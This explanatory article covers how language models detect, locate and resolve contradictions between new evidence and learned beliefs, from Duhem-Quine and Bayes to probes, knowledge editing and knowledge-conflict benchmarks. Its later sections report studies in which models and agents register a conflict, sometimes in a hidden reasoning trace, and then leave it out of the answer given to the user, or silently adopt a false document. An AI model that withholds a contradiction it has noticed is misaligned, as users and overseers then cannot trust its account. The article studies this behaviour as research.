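# How trained AI systems find which of their beliefs new evidence contradicts

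## Why a contradiction does not say which belief is wrong

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and in the process they learn many facts, such as capitals, birthdays and who works for whom. Some of these facts go out of date, and some were wrong from the start. When better information arrives, part of the model has to change for its answers to improve. Localisation is the task of identifying the weights, internal representations or stored entries responsible for an output that new evidence contradicts. Researchers often call what a model has learned its beliefs. A stored belief is an association that a trained model reliably produces without help from its prompt, and the term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

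Suppose a model has learned that a woman named Ana works at a firm called Norvik, and that Norvik is in Oslo. To the question where Ana works, it answers Oslo. Then a new text turns up, in the prompt or in the next batch of training data, with the sentence "Ana works in Lisbon". At least four things could be wrong:

- Ana's employer. She may have left Norvik for a firm in Lisbon.
- Norvik's location. The firm may have moved, or may never have been in Oslo.
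- The assumption that people work where their firm is. Ana may work remotely, or in a branch office.
- The text. It may contain a mistake or a lie, or concern a different Ana.

The model's beliefs about Ana's employer, Norvik's address and where people work are each compatible with the new sentence. Ana can work for Norvik and be based in Lisbon if Norvik has moved or she works from home. The contradiction arises only if the model holds all three beliefs and also trusts the text.

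### The Duhem-Quine problem

Philosophers of science have known this predicament for more than a century. Write $E$ for the belief about Ana's employer, $L$ for Norvik's location, $P$ for the assumption about workplaces and $R$ for the reliability of the text. Together $E$, $L$ and $P$ imply that Ana works in Oslo, while $R$ implies that she works in Lisbon. All that follows is

$$\lnot E \lor \lnot L \lor \lnot P \lor \lnot R,$$

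in words, that at least one of the four is false. Logic goes no further.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued that a failed prediction in physics shows that at least one of the hypotheses behind it is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit with a further planet, Vulcan, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong. Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to find Neptune, died convinced that Vulcan existed (Gershman, 2019).

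In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the argument from physics to everything a person believes. He wrote that statements about the world meet experience "only as a corporate body", and that a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. He thought people tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. Given evidence against the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street, they revise that belief and leave physics alone. By that standard, the belief about Ana's employer is the natural one to revise. Changing it affects one person, whereas changing Norvik's address affects everyone who works there, and dropping the assumption about workplaces affects nearly everybody. But the preference for small changes comes from the person revising the beliefs, not from the sentence about Lisbon.

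Larry Laudan, a later philosopher of science, objected that Quine's argument shows only that many revisions are possible, not that all of them are reasonable. Ordinary principles of good reasoning may well be enough to choose one. One reply on Quine's behalf, given in the encyclopedia, is that those principles are also part of the web of belief and can themselves be revised. Even if Laudan is right and one revision is clearly the most sensible, a trained model still needs some way to rank the candidates, and the contradiction does not provide one.

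Probability theory offers one way to rank them. If exactly one of the four things is wrong, then by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{error}_i \mid \text{text}) = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{error}_i)\,P(\text{error}_i)}{\sum_j P(\text{text} \mid \text{error}_j)\,P(\text{error}_j)}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the text arrives the chance of an error is 10% for Ana's employer, 1% for Norvik's location, 5% for the assumption about workplaces and 2% for the text. Suppose also that each error would make the sentence about Lisbon equally likely. The error is then about 56% likely to be in the employer, 28% in the assumption, 11% in the text and 6% in the firm's location. If the same sentence came from a careless website with a 20% chance of error, the probability that the text is wrong would rise to 56%, and the probability for the employer would fall to 28%.

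Philosophers disagree about whether this solves Duhem's problem or only restates it. *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who thinks the problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian solution. The philosopher Deborah Mayo denies that the Bayesian reconstruction shows which hypothesis to blame. She says scientists solve such problems by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately from the main one. For Ana, that would mean looking up Norvik's address or finding out where her colleagues work. This seems more practical, but it requires evidence that a model updating on a single sentence does not have.

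Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. To judge whether a model responded sensibly, a grader therefore has to know the model's background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing models that had taken these beliefs into account.

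Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether language models share Quine's preference for keeping general beliefs and giving up particular ones. They used 1,709 general scientific facts, each paired with an observation against it and an explanation that would save the fact. When asked for the best explanation of the observation, every model kept the general fact more than 60% of the time, and the GPT models did so in about 80% of cases. When asked which statement to revise, the models often reversed this preference. Google's largest Flan-T5 model kept the fact in 83.1% of cases on the first question but only 7.1% on the second. The wording of the revision task may explain part of this, because to keep the fact a model had to revise a hard-to-parse negative sentence such as "There is no misidentification or mistake in observation". The models are also old. Still,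 a stable ranking of beliefs should not depend so heavily on how the question is phrased.

### Registering, locating, revising

Registering a conflict, locating it and revising the belief are separate steps that are easy to confuse. A system registers a conflict when something in it differs depending on whether the new text agrees with what it has learned. The system, or a researcher, locates the conflict by identifying what produced the contradicted answer. The system revises the belief when whatever produced that answer changes. A model can register that "Ana works in Lisbon" conflicts with its training without changing anything, and a training step can overwrite the answer "Oslo" even if nothing registered a conflict.

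In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) compared how well GPT-3.5 notices a conflict with how well it locates one. They had the model write a short passage about each of 9,083 subjects, then changed one name or detail to produce a passage that contradicted it. With a plain prompt, the model recognised only 14% of the contradictory passages as conflicting with what it knew, though it raised almost no false alarms. The best prompting method raised its F1 score, which combines missed conflicts and false alarms in one number with a maximum of 1, to 0.80. When the researchers asked whether the conflict affected the answer to a particular question, the best score was 0.62. Some of that drop comes from noisier test items, since human checkers found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of the items for the easier task and 83.5% for the harder one.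 The experiment also tested only whether the model could locate the conflicting detail in a passage, which doesn't show which of its weights produce the belief that the detail contradicts.

The wrong belief may be located in different parts of an AI system. It can be in the weights, which are numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the model answers, so changing them affects every later conversation. It can also be in the representations, which are temporary vectors that the model computes while it processes a prompt. Changing the vector at the word "Ana" can change one answer from Oslo to Lisbon without affecting the next conversation. Some systems also have a separate memory, such as a database with the entry "Ana, employer: Norvik", and fetch text from it into the prompt. A person can read, date and delete such an entry, but can't do any of this with a single weight.

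### Types of conflict

Most researchers use three labels from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which Jeripity Venkata (2026) summarises in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. One of these, context-memory conflict, is a disagreement between the text in a model's prompt and what its weights encode. For example, the prompt contains "Ana works in Lisbon" but the weights yield Oslo. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a prevalent cause.

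Inter-context conflict is a disagreement between texts in the same prompt, such as two retrieved documents that place Ana in different cities. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 examples of six kinds. Where a correct answer existed, the best of seven models reached 68.0% accuracy on conflicts over time, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on conflicts that arise from a chain of inference. In the other three kinds, both sides can be right. For example, the two documents may be about different people called Ana, in which case there is nothing to revise. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a variant found in AI agents, where an agent's memory of past facts conflicts with its skills, the written procedures it follows. A memory entry might place Ana in Lisbon while a procedure for booking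 her meetings still uses Oslo time.

Intra-memory conflict is a disagreement between two associations encoded in a model's weights. The usual sign is that the model answers "Oslo" to one phrasing of a question and "Lisbon" to another. Contradictory training data can cause it. So can training that only partly resolves a context-memory conflict, adding the Lisbon association from the new text without removing the Oslo one.

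These labels record where the two sides of a conflict are but not why they disagree, which matters just as much for the repair. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) classifies conflicts by cause, separating outdated information from misinformation and from real differences of opinion. If Ana moved last month, "Ana works in Oslo" was true and the system should keep it as a belief about the past, but if the old record was a typing error, the system should drop the belief entirely. Logicians make a related distinction between updating beliefs because the world has changed and revising beliefs that were mistaken, as *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* notes.

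### How a transformer produces and changes an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. With $x_{\text{pre}}^{l}$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, write the two additions as

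$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + f_{\text{attn}}^{l}(x_{\text{pre}}^{l}), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + f_{\text{mlp}}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l}).$$

The term $f_{\text{attn}}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. In the prompt "Ana works in the city of", a head can carry information from the position of "Ana" to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The term $f_{\text{mlp}}$ is the output of the MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Researchers often model the MLP layer as a store of key-value associations. In this view, one weight matrix responds to patterns in the incoming vector (the keys), and a second adds content for each pattern that matched (the values). After the last layer, another matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at the last position into a score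 for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Training changes the weights by way of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For the new sentence about Ana it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(\text{Lisbon} \mid \text{Ana works in}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. At a probability of 2% for "Lisbon" the loss is about 3.9, and at 90% it is about 0.1. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. This is the standard method of credit assignment, that is, of working out how much each part of a system contributed to an error. But the loss contains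 no term for Ana's employer or Norvik's address. Any change that makes "Lisbon" more probable after those words lowers it, including one that simply ties "Ana" to "Lisbon" and leaves the beliefs behind the old answer as they were.

Fine-tuning means continuing this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. One form of it, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction to it, so that the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. LoRA limits the form of the change, but it reveals little about where any particular fact is stored, and the engineer who chooses which matrices to correct usually doesn't know.

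Researchers look inside a model with tools such as probes, the logit lens and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations, for example whether the text in the prompt contradicts a stored belief. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The logit lens applies the final matrix $W_U$ to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Activation patching can show that a component affects the output, because it replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures how the output changes.

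Pham and colleagues used the logit lens and patching together on a case very like Ana's. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving some of them two biographies that disagreed about an employer or a university. They further trained GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, on these biographies, then gave it the opening words that the two biographies shared, up to the first token where they differed. With the logit lens, they measured how much each layer's attention and MLP parts raised the probability of either answer. The largest contributions came from layers 21 to 47, and attention contributed more than the MLPs. These measurements locate where the answer reaches the output position, but they don't show that those layers store it, since attention heads copy information from elsewhere.

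The patching required a clean activation to insert, but the model had learned both versions of the disputed fact. The activations therefore came from a second copy of the model, trained on the same people with only one biography each. Patching in activations for the correct fact could steer the conflicted model towards the correct answer.

### When localisation has succeeded

The usual tests come from research on knowledge editing, which changes a chosen fact in a trained model by making a small, targeted adjustment to its weights or adding a memory. Hase and colleagues describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ana, works in, Lisbon). After the edit, the model should give the new object for both the original phrasing and others. Facts that the new one entails should also change, so if Lisbon is the new object, the model should now say that Ana works in Portugal.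 Neutral facts, such as the year of her birth, should stay the same. If someone changes the weights, representations or entries they have identified and the model passes these tests, the localisation was good enough for the purpose, even if the fact also has traces elsewhere.

The difficulty is that the facts to test depend on which belief was wrong.

| The error was in | What should change | What should stay |
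|---|---|---|
| Ana's employer | her firm, her colleagues, her city | Norvik in Oslo, and its other staff there |
| Norvik's location | the city of everyone at its head office | Ana's employer |
| The assumption about workplaces | Ana's city, and some confidence about other people's | Ana's employer, Norvik in Oslo |
| The text | trust in its source | Ana in Oslo |

Suppose a model is updated to believe that Ana works in Lisbon. A test that counts it as damage if the model also moves her colleagues there is right if Ana changed jobs, but wrong if her firm moved. Editing datasets rarely contain the information needed to tell which happened. Hase and colleagues observe that a typical item is a bare pair, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source and no surrounding conversation. Even a reliable source can leave the consequences open. If we learned that Barack Obama and Justin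 Trudeau were citizens of the same country, both could be American or both Canadian, and nobody can say with confidence what probability a model should then give to either. To get around this, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on generated sentences about a simplified world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, which gives an exact target probability for every related fact. This works because they built the world themselves, and nobody has such targets for a model trained on ordinary text.

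## How a model registers a contradiction, and whether it says so

A high loss can signal that a new text contradicts what a model has learned, but the loss can be just as high when the text is about someone the model has never come across. Suppose the model knows nothing about a man named Tomas, and after "Tomas works in" it spreads its probability evenly over fifty cities. "Lisbon" then has a probability of 2% and a loss of 3.9. Now suppose that after "Ana works in" the model gives "Oslo" 90% and "Lisbon" 2%, and divides the remaining 8% among the other 48 cities. The loss on "Lisbon" is again 3.9, even though the sentence about Ana contradicts a stored belief and the one about Tomas only adds a fact.

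The gradients of the two sentences do differ. If $z_v$ is the score that the model gives to a token $v$ and $p_v$ is the resulting probability, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = \text{Lisbon}],$$

where the last term is 1 for "Lisbon" and 0 for every other token. For both sentences the derivative is −0.98 at "Lisbon", so training pushes that score up equally hard. For Ana it is also +0.90 at "Oslo", which means that training pushes one established answer down. For Tomas the downward push is only 0.02 on each of 49 cities. The whole gradient vector has a length of about 1.33 for Ana and 0.99 for Tomas.

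A detector can use this difference, or the difference in the probabilities themselves, but it will still make mistakes. If Tomas has a Norwegian surname, the model may confidently guess Oslo without having read anything about him. Its output for that guess looks much like its output when it remembers where Ana works.

### Sorting statements into novel, familiar and dissonant

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts statements into three classes: familiar statements, which the model has already learned; novel statements, which add something new; and dissonant statements, which contradict what the model has learned. The familiar statements were 1,000 facts on which the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2. The dissonant statements came from CounterFact, which pairs true statements with false versions of them. CounterFact has no novel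 statements, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 invent some. For example, it changed "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan".

The classifier then works in four steps:

1. Run the statement forward through the model and record the activations at four weight matrices in every layer, two in the attention part and two in the MLP.
2. Compute the loss, run the backward pass and record the gradients at the same places, without updating any weights.
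3. Reduce each layer's activations and gradients to a few summary statistics: the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles. Some versions first scale these values by a running record of the model's earlier training.
4. Give the statistics to a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the classes, or to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

With the fine-tuned model, the support vector machine sorted 99.5% of statements correctly and the random forest 98.8%. Guessing would get about a third right. The researchers repeated the test on the pre-trained GPT-2, using 600 facts it had already learned for the familiar class. The support vector machine then sorted 94.7% correctly and the random forest 92.8%.

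The result for the pre-trained model is more informative. Clemente and colleagues think fine-tuning had somewhat overfitted the model to the 1,000 facts, which would leave their gradients near zero and make them easy to recognise. Consistent with this, gradients alone gave up to 92% accuracy on the fine-tuned model, while activations alone gave only about 80%. On the pre-trained model, either kind of feature gave about 90%, and the two together did better. The record of earlier training mattered little. The support vector machine still reached 94.4% without it, which helps outsiders, who rarely have such a record.

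Plain surprise explains much of this success. In another test, the researchers gave the classifier only four probabilities per statement, three for its last tokens and one for the full statement, and it still sorted 85.2% of the statements correctly on the pre-trained model. Adding the model's 100 most likely next tokens and a histogram of all its probabilities raised accuracy to 98.3%, above the score from activations and gradients. Surprise alone is therefore not enough, as the example of Ana and Tomas suggests, but the model's ordinary predictions contain enough information to sort these statements. The experiment gives no reason to think the network has a separate mechanism for detecting conflicts.

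It also leaves the hardest cases untested. One of the invented facts reads "Lorien Ilithar was born amidst the Elvish", and a classifier could learn to recognise fantasy names instead of new information. In practice, most new facts concern ordinary places and people like Tomas. The contradictions are also easy, because a CounterFact statement directly contradicts a fact the model has learned. The contradiction in "Ana works in Lisbon" is only indirect, and nobody knows whether the classifier would label that sentence dissonant or novel. Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that their statements are simple and that real conflicts vary in degree.

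They think the classifier could filter facts before training, since in their later experiments training on dissonant facts damaged unrelated knowledge far more than training on novel ones. The classifier needs labelled examples of each class, so someone must already know what the model believes about a fair number of facts.

### Reading a conflict from the residual stream

When the contradicting text arrives in a prompt, there is usually no training step and so no gradient to read. A probe has to find the conflict in the activations of the forward pass. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for it in Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They first asked the model each question without any passage and recorded the answer. Then they asked again, this time with a passage that either supported the recorded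 answer or contradicted it. At the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces the first word of its answer, they took the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from each layer and fitted a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a learned set of weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

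The probe did no better than chance in the early layers. Its accuracy rose above chance near layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14, and fell slightly towards the end. Llama2-7B, an older model, showed the same trend. After layer 14, probes on the separate attention and MLP outputs did clearly worse than the probe on the whole residual stream, so the later layers may add little new information about the conflict.

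This result could also mean that the probe detects names that don't fit the rest of the passage. The passages came from NQSwap, a dataset that creates conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with a different name. If someone replaces "Oslo" with "Lisbon" in an article about Norvik, the article may still mention the fjord and the Norwegian parliament. A model could notice that mismatch without holding any belief about Norvik. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the passages that contradicted the model were the ones with swapped names.

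The late appearance of the signal also doesn't show whether the probe detects a contradicted belief or a misplaced name, since both would show up late. The probe reads only the last position, and in the early layers attention may not have carried much information there from the passage.

A better test would use questions that the model gets wrong on its own. Suppose it believes that Norvik is in Bergen. The original article, which gives Oslo, then contradicts the model's belief, while a doctored article that gives Bergen agrees with it but contains a swapped name. The probe should respond to the original article if it detects conflict, and to the doctored one if it detects swapped names. Until someone runs such a test, the 90% is best read as the probe's accuracy at separating two sets of passages, some unknown part of which reflects the model's beliefs.

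Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with a second probe, trained only on the contradicting passages to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. All of these passages had a swapped name, so the probe could not use the swap to tell the two cases apart. It improved up to about layer 16, slightly later than the first probe, and the researchers suggest that the model detects a conflict before it decides which source to follow. That order is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The peaks are only about two layers apart and come from separately trained probes, and an easier distinction may be readable at an earlier layer. The probes also don't identify the components that decide the answer.

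### Detecting conflicts token by token

A model that reasons at length may encounter a contradiction hundreds of words into its response, where a single check at the end of the prompt would miss it. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks every token as the model generates it. They worked with three models that take images and text and write out their reasoning before answering.

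The researchers distinguish two senses of conflict. An objective conflict exists when two sources disagree, for example when a photo shows something that contradicts the model's training. An effective conflict arises at a particular step, when the model relies on incompatible facts. An objective conflict may never become effective, because the model may reason about the rest of the photo without using the disputed detail. The researchers collected more than 7,500 reasoning traces from prompts with an objective conflict and found effective conflicts in 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model. Even then, only 4% to 7% of the tokens belonged to a conflict.

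For each token, the probe chooses among four labels: no conflict, image against training, text against training, and image against text. It correctly left 88.7% of the tokens without a conflict unflagged, but missed 46.6% of those with one. At these rates, if 5% of tokens belong to a conflict, only about one in five flagged tokens is a real case.

The figures are much better for whole spans of text. A linear probe reached an AUC of 93.2% to 98.8% when each span was given the highest score within it. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random example of the right class above a random example of any other class. However, the spans came from the annotations, and a live detector would have to find their boundaries.

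Adding up the signals over a whole trace also revealed which kind of conflict the prompt contained. For conflicts between text and training, the method was right every time in two of the models. But this was the only kind of conflict without a visual component, so differences in the type of task may have helped. The two visual kinds were harder to tell apart. In one model, 25.1% of the traces with a conflict between image and text were classified as conflicts between image and training.

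As in Llama3-8B, the signal was strongest well past the first layers, in layers 15 to 22 of the two models with 7 billion weights and as late as layer 39 in the one with 11 billion. But what the signal represents depends on the labels, which a language model produced from the text of the reasoning traces. The probe therefore learned to predict when the labeling model would classify the output as showing a conflict. The labels would miss any conflict that affected the probed model but didn't show in its writing.

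Tang and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the output. At the layer with the strongest conflict signal, they added a learned direction to the residual stream to steer the model towards the more reliable source. In one of the smaller models, this lowered the rate of conflicts between image and text from 0.10 to 0.07 but raised the rate for conflicts between text and training from 0.15 to 0.20. One would expect a more consistent effect if the model relied on a single conflict signal at that layer.

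### How often models mention a conflict

Users see none of these signals unless the model mentions the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often five widely used models do so. They selected 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document that confidently defended a wrong answer. In one medical question, the correct treatment for a man with a stab wound is to drain the sac around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs.

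In the first experiment, the researchers showed the models such a document, or a passage from one of two existing collections of false evidence, and asked for an answer with a short justification. Another language model judged whether the response explicitly flagged the conflict. Only about a third of responses did, although every prompt contained a conflict. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Flagging correlated with keeping the correct answer in all five models, but this doesn't show that noticing the conflict protected the answer.

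The researchers also compared the justification with the reasoning trace, the text that a model generates before its answer and that chat products often hide. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict considerably more often in the trace than in the justification, so they sometimes wrote it down and then left it out of the part meant for the user. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged many more conflicts in the justification than in the trace, so a trace that doesn't mention a conflict is poor evidence that the model failed to register it.

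In the most common failure, which Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, the model follows the false document and never mentions a problem. They describe this as the model never registering the conflict, but their only evidence is the text the models wrote, and a probe might have found a signal of the conflict inside the same models. In other cases, most often with the Gemini and Qwen models, the model flagged the conflict and followed the document anyway. There the text does show that the model registered the conflict, even though it gave the wrong answer.

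In a second experiment, the models received realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol with the enclosed document. They flagged a conflict for nearly all of the least plausible false claims but for only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which are also the hardest for a user to catch. The models rated plausibility themselves, so part of this pattern may be circular. If a model has strongly learned that a claim is false, it will probably both rate the claim as implausible and object to it.

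The researchers also had a language model write documents based on the correct answers, to see how often the tested models would raise a false alarm. The tested models still flagged some conflicts in these documents, but far fewer. Some of these flags may be justified, because the language model that wrote the documents could have introduced errors.

### Agents that notice a conflict and leave it out

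An AI agent, which searches the web and uses other tools over many steps, has more chances to notice a contradiction and more chances to lose track of it. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, evaluated four agent systems on tasks where the underlying language model had a confident but wrong answer in advance. They scored three behaviours:

- Identify: the agent recognises a conflict or a gap in its knowledge somewhere before its final response.
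- Solve: after recognising it, the agent makes a new tool call and then finishes properly. The attempt counts even if the answer is wrong.
- Escalate: when the final answer is wrong, the response admits some uncertainty.

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified conflicts with an F1 score of 90.0% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. But on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require many steps of research, only 13.9% of its wrong answers acknowledged uncertainty. For the OpenHands agent with GPT-5, the figure was 1.6%. Across all agents and task sets, the combinations with the highest accuracy tended to have the lowest rates of admitted uncertainty. This doesn't show that accuracy makes agents less likely to admit uncertainty, because the task sets differ in difficulty and the researchers never ran the same language model in different agent systems.

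Sun and colleagues also found that in runs that ended with a wrong answer, the first mention of the correct answer most often came in the first tenth of the run. They conclude that agents detect conflicts early and then fail to follow them up. The count shows only that the correct answer often appeared early, since an agent can list it among several candidates without noticing that it contradicts anything. The score for identifying conflicts also needs caution. Reporting a conflict counts as correct on tasks where the model started with a false belief and as a false alarm on control tasks, but an agent may find websites that disagree in either kind of task. A language model did the scoring. When three people judged a sample of the same passages, they agreed with one another on 76.0% of the decisions about identifying a conflict and 85.3% of those about admitting uncertainty.

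A short addition to the system prompt asked the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, this raised the share of wrong answers that admitted uncertainty from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. So the agents could already express doubt, but usually didn't unless asked. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%, and most of the other combinations showed a similar trade-off. The new admissions don't prove that the agents had detected a particular conflict, because a model told to look for doubts can express them about almost anything.

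### Asking the model to diagnose the conflict

Developers can also prompt a model to identify the contradiction directly. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested such a prompt for systems that fetch documents and answer from them. The model first writes the answer the document implies, then the answer it would give from its own knowledge. It compares the two, identifies the claim in the document that causes any disagreement, and resolves the conflict in a final answer.

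On 2,250 questions with deliberately falsified documents, this procedure raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.0% to 78.1%. A simple instruction to override the document when it conflicts with established facts reached 73.5%, so the detailed steps account for less than a third of the gain. The step that picks out the conflicting claim seems to matter, since accuracy fell to 65.1% without it. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, though, this step locates the conflict only in the text, not in the weights. With accurate documents, however, the procedure lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, which suggests that the model often rejected good evidence.

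A written diagnosis may look convincing without having influenced the answer. To check this, Chen and colleagues inserted a false statement into the model's notes, "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists", and had the model continue from there. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative loss of 64.1%. The same change made almost no difference in three Claude models, with relative losses between −3% and +7%. The procedure had made those models slightly more accurate too, by 2 to 5 percentage points, but apparently not because they relied on what they had written about the conflict. Even for Gemini the evidence is mixed, because the inserted sentence both denies the conflict and tells the model to trust the document, and Gemini may simply have followed that instruction.

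The weakest step is asking the model for its own answer, because the document is already in the prompt. If the document puts Ana in Lisbon, the model may give "Lisbon" as its own belief, and the comparison will then show no conflict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as an answer given under their prompt, which may differ from what the model would say unaided. Asking first in a separate conversation, without the document, avoids the problem. Zhao and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all used this method to establish what their models believed before showing them anything that contradicted it.

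## How a model settles a conflict between its prompt and its memory

Suppose a model's weights yield "Oslo" as the place where Ana works, and its prompt contains the sentence "Ana works in Lisbon". A probe may be able to detect the conflict in the residual stream, but detecting it doesn't show which city the model will name. The last layer gives each city a score, and the model usually names the city with the higher score. Some researchers study what affects the choice by changing the prompt and counting how often the model gives each answer. Others measure how much each component of the model adds to either score.

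### Why earlier studies disagreed

Studies that count how often models follow the prompt over their memory have produced very different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that argued for a wrong answer, and models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Models in the first study followed the passage at most 53% of the time, so the gap between the two results is at least 43 percentage points. Jeripity Venkata describes a gap of 49 points, but this subtracts the rate of ignoring the passage in the first study from the rate of following it in the second.

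Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that the passages differed in coherence, but the paper acknowledges not having tested this directly. A swapped name may not fit the rest of its passage, while a passage written around the wrong answer does not have this problem. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) provides better evidence because it tested the same models on the same facts, using both single false sentences and coherent false paragraphs. Averaged over six sets of facts, Google's small Gemma-2b model gave the true answer 78.1% of the time when nothing contradicted it, 11.3% after one false sentence and 0.2% after a coherent false paragraph. The paragraphs also contained more supporting detail, so coherence may not be the only cause.

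Studies also differ in the situation they create. Jeripity Venkata distinguishes three, called regimes, and predicts what should matter most in each:

- The prompt contains only a document and a question. The quality of the document should matter most.
- The model has already given its own answer before the document appears. How well it learned the fact should matter most.
- The instructions specify which source to use. They should matter more than anything else.

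To test these predictions, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and sorted them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
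|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, but three of them almost never followed it when told to use their own knowledge. The second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, which may account for part of the change. The rates in the last column come from 100 of the questions. They seem to exclude answers that matched neither option, because they agree with the paper's breakdown by popularity only if those answers are left out. For Gemini, that would exclude about half of the answers.

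The results for the second situation are harder to interpret. To make a model commit to an answer, the experiment placed its earlier reply in the conversation, so the prompt contained both that answer and the one contradicting it. The model could copy "Oslo" from its own reply without recalling anything from its weights, which would make this partly a conflict between two texts in the prompt. But copying alone doesn't explain why models kept their answers about famous facts more often, since an earlier reply about an obscure film is just as easy to copy.

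The prompt's wording made a difference here too. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the prompt described the model's earlier reply, and 84.0% of the time when that reply appeared as an earlier turn of the conversation. The second version also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the form of the reply was not the only difference between them.

### How strongly and how uniquely a model learned a fact

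The difference between famous and obscure subjects suggests that well-learned facts are harder to override. Jeripity Venkata describes how well a model has learned a fact in terms of strength and uniqueness. Strength is how often the fact appeared in the training data, and uniqueness is how consistently the same version appeared. If a thousand web pages mention Ana's employer but name three different firms, the model's belief about her employer may be strong but not unique.

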